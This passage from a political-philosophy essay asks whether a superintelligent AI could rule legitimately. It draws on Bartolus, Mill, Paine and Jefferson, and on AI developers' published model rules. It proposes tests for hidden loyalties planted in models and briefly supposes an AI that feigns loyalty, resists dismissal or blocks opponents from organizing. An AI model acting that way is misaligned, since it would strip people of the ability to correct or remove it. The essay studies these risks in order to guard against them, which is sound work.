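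Governments could preserve their ability to dismiss an AI by making people practice working without it. Suppose a health service runs without its AI for two weeks a year, and humans make fatal errors at twice the AI's rate. The year's total rises from 52 weeks' worth of the AI's errors to 54, or about 4 percent. That increase might be acceptable in exchange for being able to dismiss the AI, but the extra deaths would be identifiable, and a benevolent superintelligence would point them out. If humans made errors at 50 times the AI's rate, the total would nearly triple, and few governments would keep the exercise going.

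An AI might also hand power back voluntarily, for example because it had dealt with the emergency that led people to put it in charge. Its subjects would then regain their freedom only because their ruler had decided to return it.

### Control over the training

Hibbard's first objection applies to all three routes. Whoever trains the AI chooses its goals, so a law that gives the AI power may in effect give power to its developer. In 2012, Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately learned the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters". Muehlhauser agreed that the political problem was very hard, but doubted that the public could decide such matters wisely and said that experts might do no better.

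If the developer of an AI ruler can retrain it after it takes office, the developer rules, but if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct its mistakes. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each change would help, provided they could tell what the change did.

Present-day developers don't claim to be building rulers, and their published rules discourage AI rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its AI to have. Its contributors include Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who had both criticized the idea of staking the future on one powerful machine. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to take part in coups. It also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it,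 and thinks humans should avoid giving AIs irrevocable power for now.

These rules address the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, but Anthropic can remove Claude's refusals by retraining it, so they protect outsiders only if outsiders would find out. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* similarly complains that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but says little about how anyone could hold Anthropic to account. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, and notes that it does not settle who is in charge of amending it.

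OpenAI rejects the idea of a sovereign more explicitly. In March 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* stated that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the company's rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that if models chose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. In October it reorganized the rules around five values, including human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, but only "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in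 philosophy to the old one.

An obedient AI is ill-suited to rule, but it would be very useful to a human who wanted to. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the rules and limits within which everyone else directs its models. So the company has declined to let its AI decide what is good for humanity, but has kept a position from which someone could make that decision.

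The people closest to these systems are not confident that they can control them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Internal use could also give a few people exclusive control of the most powerful AI in the world, which is one of the conditions for a coup. Giving outside inspectors access without releasing the model publicly would reduce that danger.

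### Evidence that a legitimate route exists

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could come to power with people's free agreement, but some of the requirements can be tested now. One is that governments can still make an AI developer act against its own interests. If the European Commission ordered a leading company to withdraw its best model and the company complied, that would be modest evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the order covered models used only inside the company and inspectors could confirm that the company had stopped using them.

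Outsiders must also be able to detect a hidden loyalty in an AI. To test this, one team could train 20 models and secretly make ten of them favor a particular person, and a second team could try to identify the ten. If the second team kept succeeding, even against people who had spent years learning to deceive it, a legislature would have some reason to believe a developer's claim that its AI served everyone. If the second team did no better than chance, the legislature would have to rely on the developer's word when appointing an AI.

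An AI that gives up a minor post when asked might be loyal, or it might be waiting for a better one. Its good behavior is therefore weaker evidence than a test showing that people can remove it even when it tries to stay, to the extent that anyone can run such a test safely.

The timing of these tests may matter most. The tests are useful only if people run them before handing over trust, while they can still act on a bad result. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge to hand over trust too early.

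## Which objections concern the route to power and which the end state

If a superintelligence came to power with everyone's free agreement, only some objections to its rule would disappear. Lawyers have separated complaints about how rulers gained power from complaints about how they use it since at least the fourteenth century, when Bartolus of Sassoferrato tried to work out which lords of the Italian cities were tyrants.

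### Bartolus's two kinds of tyrant

Bartolus, who taught Roman law at Perugia and died in 1357, thought a ruler could be a tyrant either because he had no right to the office (*ex defectu tituli*) or because he used a rightful office for his own good instead of the common good (*ex parte exercitii*). *Francisco de Vitoria y la cuestión del tiranicidio* (Langella, 2015) lists ten signs of tyrannical conduct that Bartolus drew from earlier writers, among them filling the city with spies and discouraging study. Bartolus thought the most telling signs were keeping citizens divided and making them poor.

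Bartolus did not treat election or appointment as proof of a right to rule. Many lords of his day had won elections, and some had also paid the emperor or the pope to appoint them. As Garnett and Ryan (2024) explain in the *Introduction* to his political tracts, he held that an election gave no title if hired men had frightened the voters, if exiles couldn't take part, or if the winner had occupied the city's fortresses beforehand. He also described a "veiled" tyrant. According to Szymańska (2021), in *Tyrania cicha i zawoalowana według traktatu De tyranno Bartolusa de Saxoferrato*, such a tyrant quietly gathers power while the old laws and offices stay in place, so citizens may not know who really governs them. An AI that came to rule gradually, without anyone deciding that it should, would fit this description well.

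If an AI took office fairly and ruled only for the common good, Bartolus would have no reason to call it a tyrant, but Sparrow would still say that it dominated people. Bartolus looked at how a ruler got power and what he did with it, whereas a republican like Pettit also asks whether the people control the ruler.

Bartolus may have felt less need to ask this because he assumed that every city had a superior, the emperor or the pope, who ought to depose a tyrant. He knew that these superiors often failed to do so, and he allowed citizens to band together against a tyrant if they couldn't get a superior's help. A sovereign superintelligence would have no superior, and citizens who banded together against it would probably lose.

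### Three changes to the scenario

One way to sort the objections is to start with a superintelligence that has final authority over the world, change one thing about it, and see which objections are left. The three changes are:

- A fair vote: the AI takes office by a worldwide vote that everyone can take part in. Nobody threatens the voters, and neither the AI nor its developer already controls anything that would make refusal dangerous (the modern equivalent of the fortresses).
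- No error: the AI is never wrong about the facts or about what is good for people, and it never acts for anyone's private gain.
- Dismissal: a majority of the world's people can remove the AI at any time, even if it wants to stay.

An objection concerns the route to power if a fair vote to put the AI in power would answer it, at least for the people who voted. It concerns the end state if it would still apply after such a vote but would be weaker if the AI made no errors or if people could remove the AI.

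| Objection | Fair vote | No error | Dismissal | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | Removes it for those who voted | No effect | Lets later generations refuse | Route |
| Enlightened despotism | Removes part | Removes part | Removes most | End state |
| Domination | No effect | No effect | Removes it | End state |
| Designer error | No effect | Removes it | Helps if people notice in time | End state |
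| Loss of plurality | No effect | Removes part | Removes part | End state |
| Eugenic ancestry | No effect | No effect | No effect | The belief |
| Likeness to religion | No effect | No effect | No effect | The belief |

The table doesn't show how likely anyone is to achieve these changes. People know how to hold a vote but not how to build an AI that never makes mistakes.

### The hard cases

A fair vote answers the complaint that someone seized power, but some people think consent requires more than a vote. Rost contrasts two accounts of consent. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. For Jürgen Habermas, laws must come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A constitution that put an AI in charge might conceivably pass Rawls's test, although Rost thinks it would fail both. It would clearly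 fail Habermas's, because citizens would discuss one decision and the AI would make the rest. Someone who agrees with Habermas may therefore say "nobody consented" when they are objecting to the end state.

The charge of enlightened despotism also concerns both the route to power and the end state. Hughes complained partly that a small group hoped to get around politics. That complaint wouldn't apply to a group that won a fair worldwide vote, because it would have had to persuade billions of people. An AI that made no errors would also know what people needed, which despots have usually only claimed to know. Hughes would still object that people had stopped governing themselves.

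Letting the public dismiss the AI would answer most of that, but not all. If the public's only decision were whether to keep the AI, citizens would have much less to do than in an ordinary democracy. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should often do a job themselves even if officials would do it better, because managing common affairs trains them to keep a free constitution working. By that reasoning, citizens who only voted occasionally on whether to keep the AI might become bad at making even that decision.

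An AI that never made a mistake could still dominate people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) helps explain why. It argues that rules made by AI agents would not count as law if they lacked generality and publicity, and that enforcing them would be arbitrary power. An AI that was always right could decide each case on its merits without ever announcing a rule, so nobody could know in advance what they were allowed to do. Requiring the AI to publish general rules would fix this problem, but people would still have no control over the rules. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican idea of freedom to the AI that people use today, recommends giving people ways to hold the more powerful party to account, the most drastic of which is dismissal.

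A fair route to power doesn't rule out designer error. The designers make their mistake before the AI takes office, and voters can fairly elect an AI with a hidden flaw. Dismissal would help only if people noticed the flaw before the AI did something irreversible, and Karnofsky was worried about flaws that people wouldn't notice in time.

The objection about plurality is the hardest to classify as concerning the route or the end state. One reason to want many powers is to insure against a bad ruler, and a ruler that never errs would remove that reason. Another is Carlsmith's tolerance for people with different values. If none of those people is mistaken, freedom from error doesn't determine whose values the AI should follow. The power to dismiss the AI only partly helps, because a country with 1 percent of the world's people could never dismiss it alone and would be stuck with it if everyone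 else liked it.

A right to leave would solve that country's problem. But a country that left could build the doomsday device that Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent. If the AI kept the power to stop that, the country wouldn't really have left.

### Objections to the belief itself

None of the three changes affects the last two rows of the table, and no other change to the scenario would, because those objections are about why people believe in the vision. Even if the AI won a fair vote, never made a mistake and left office when asked, some of the people who first wanted it would still have taken their ideas from eugenicists, and some might still have believed in it because they were afraid to die.

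Other objections are about the effects the belief has today. O'Sullivan thinks the prophecy of superintelligence gives companies power, and Gebru and Torres think it excuses the way companies treat workers. If they are right, the harm is real even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and building a benevolent one later would not undo it.

However, an objection to the belief can become an objection to the machine if the belief shapes the design. For example, eugenic assumptions in the definition of "thinking better" would be an error by the designers.

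The belief could also make a vote for an AI ruler illegitimate. Bartolus held that a local strongman was still a tyrant if an emperor or pope had appointed him out of fear that refusing would lead to something worse. Voters might similarly choose an AI ruler because they had heard that a much worse superintelligence was coming whatever they did.

Fear doesn't always cancel consent, though. Someone who hires a bodyguard because there is a murderer in the neighborhood has agreed to the arrangement in a way that someone who pays the murderer to stay away has not. A company that warned voters about dangerous AI while building it, and then offered its own AI as protection, would be somewhere between the two.

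### When one vote binds everyone who comes later

The table treats the vote and the power of dismissal separately, but the vote is worth much less without the power of dismissal. If the world elected an AI that nobody could ever dismiss, the AI would rule permanently on the basis of one day's consent.

Mill considered a private version of this problem, a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The law won't enforce such a contract, and Mill agreed that it shouldn't. We normally leave people to their own choices because what they choose is some evidence of what suits them. A worker who stays in a job keeps adding to that evidence, but a slave doesn't, because he can't leave. Mill denied that freedom includes being "free not to be free". He also thought that people should perhaps have some way to withdraw from any contract that doesn't concern money.

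Mill's argument depends on the slave's being unable to leave, however well the master treats him. People under an AI they couldn't dismiss would be in the same position, even if a defender is probably right that life under a kind superintelligence would be nothing like slavery.

A better reply is that people's choices aren't very good evidence of what is good for them, so losing that evidence matters little once a superintelligence that knows better is in charge. But then the original vote wasn't very good evidence either, so a defender who gives this reply can't also rely on the vote to justify the AI's rule.

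The man in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery binds only himself, but a worldwide vote to put an AI in power would also bind everyone who voted against it and everyone born afterward. Thomas Paine attacked a similar commitment in *The Rights of Man*. The Parliament of 1688 had submitted to William and Mary on behalf of the people and their descendants "for EVER", and a century later Edmund Burke held that the promise still bound the country.

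Paine replied that no generation has the right to decide who governs the next. He accepted that old laws could remain in force, because living people can repeal them and, when they don't, "the non-repealing passes for consent". Leaving a law in place isn't consent if nobody can repeal it. Likewise, people's failure to dismiss an AI is some evidence that they accept it only if they are able to dismiss it. An AI also differs from William and Mary in that it might never die.

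In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson worked out how long a generation's decisions should last. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

Suppose 60 percent of adults voted for the AI. If supporters and opponents died at the same rate and the adult population stayed the same size, after 19 years only 30 percent of living adults would have voted for it. The 19-year figure assumes shorter lifespans than today's, so the drop would now take longer. If the AI cured aging, the drop might never happen, but the original voters could still change their minds.

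Jefferson didn't think the power to repeal laws was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from using it. He preferred laws that expired automatically. If a ruling AI had a fixed term instead of staying in office until people dismissed it, its supporters would have to organize to keep it, rather than its opponents having to organize to remove it. This would matter a great deal if the AI were good at keeping its opponents from organizing.

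One of Madison's objections in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) was that a government that expired on a set date might leave the country with no government for a while. Such a gap would be much more dangerous with an AI, since a week without it could be disastrous if it was what kept people from releasing engineered plagues.

Madison also thought the living owe something for improvements that the dead made, and gave the example of debts from a war that had saved later generations from conquest. Someone born into a world without cancer might similarly owe something to the people who put the AI in charge. But Madison wanted to make sure that the living never owed more than they had received. A country can pay off a war debt, but no amount of obedience would settle an obligation to obey the AI forever.

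Madison defended old constitutions by saying that people tacitly assent to them unless they dissent. This is close to Paine's point about repeal, and it also works only if dissent could make a difference. Jefferson later proposed a milder alternative to automatic expiry. According to Wilson Quarterly, he suggested in 1816 that a constitution should let people choose their form of government again every 19 or 20 years. Holding a regular vote on whether to keep the AI, and leaving it in office until a replacement was ready, would meet most of Jefferson's and Madison's concerns.

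### Whether an AI that people can dismiss is still sovereign

In *Six Books of the Commonwealth*, the sixteenth-century writer Jean Bodin defined sovereignty as "absolute and perpetual power". In the 1606 English translation, a sovereign commands everyone else, and nobody can command the sovereign. Bodin called rulers who hold power only until the people want it back "but trustees" (quoted in the blog post *On Sovereignty by Jean Bodin*). By his definition, if people could dismiss a ruling AI, they would be the sovereign and the AI would be their trustee.

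An AI that people could vote out might still be a sovereign in Bostrom's looser sense, because it could run the world as it saw fit between votes, but it would not have final authority.

People might also have the power to dismiss a superintelligence but never feel entitled to use it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a legitimate authority needs conditional authorization, and that deferring to a superintelligence would make this authorization unconditional because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. The danger is real but seems overstated. Patients refuse treatment from doctors who know far more than they do, and most people in the Global Dialogues survey didn't want an AI to make the rules, even a more accurate one.

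Dismissing one AI might also change very little. Mill wrote that the Russian czar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without officials, who could veto his decrees by not carrying them out. When a people revolted against such a bureaucracy, a new ruler took over but little else changed, because nobody else could do the officials' work. Similarly, people might be able to dismiss any particular AI but only replace it with another, perhaps from the same developer.

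If the AI really could be dismissed, whether it could still do what its defenders want would depend on which defenders. Those who worry about fast-moving threats would lose almost nothing, because the AI could respond within seconds and the public could judge its response afterward.

If the world could dismiss the AI, it would be a less reliable way to hold rivals to their promises. With a 2 percent chance of dismissal each year, the AI would have only about a 36 percent chance of still being in office after 50 years, and a country that doubted the AI's protection would last might secretly keep its weapons. But governments usually keep the treaties their predecessors signed, and a new AI could enforce the same agreements. A country that had disarmed would also have a strong claim on everyone else. Mill thought that people who encourage others to rely on them take on a moral obligation, even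 if they remain legally free to back out. A majority that wanted to dismiss the AI ought therefore to arrange some other protection for that country first.

Defenders who want an AI to protect the world from humanity's moral mistakes would lose most if the public could dismiss it. In Luck's story, a public with that power could still attack the aliens. And if people would ignore unwelcome moral advice, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, they would presumably also dismiss an AI that acted on it, for example by spending a large share of the world's wealth on wild animals. He wants handoff to be reversible only at an early stage, which makes sense if he wants the AI to eventually act on such advice.

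Slowing down the AI's dismissal might be a compromise. If dismissal required two votes a year apart, a three-month panic would not be enough to remove the AI. But a bad AI would also have a year to prevent the second vote. People would want a long delay only if the AI was good, and they would have to choose the delay before they knew whether it was.
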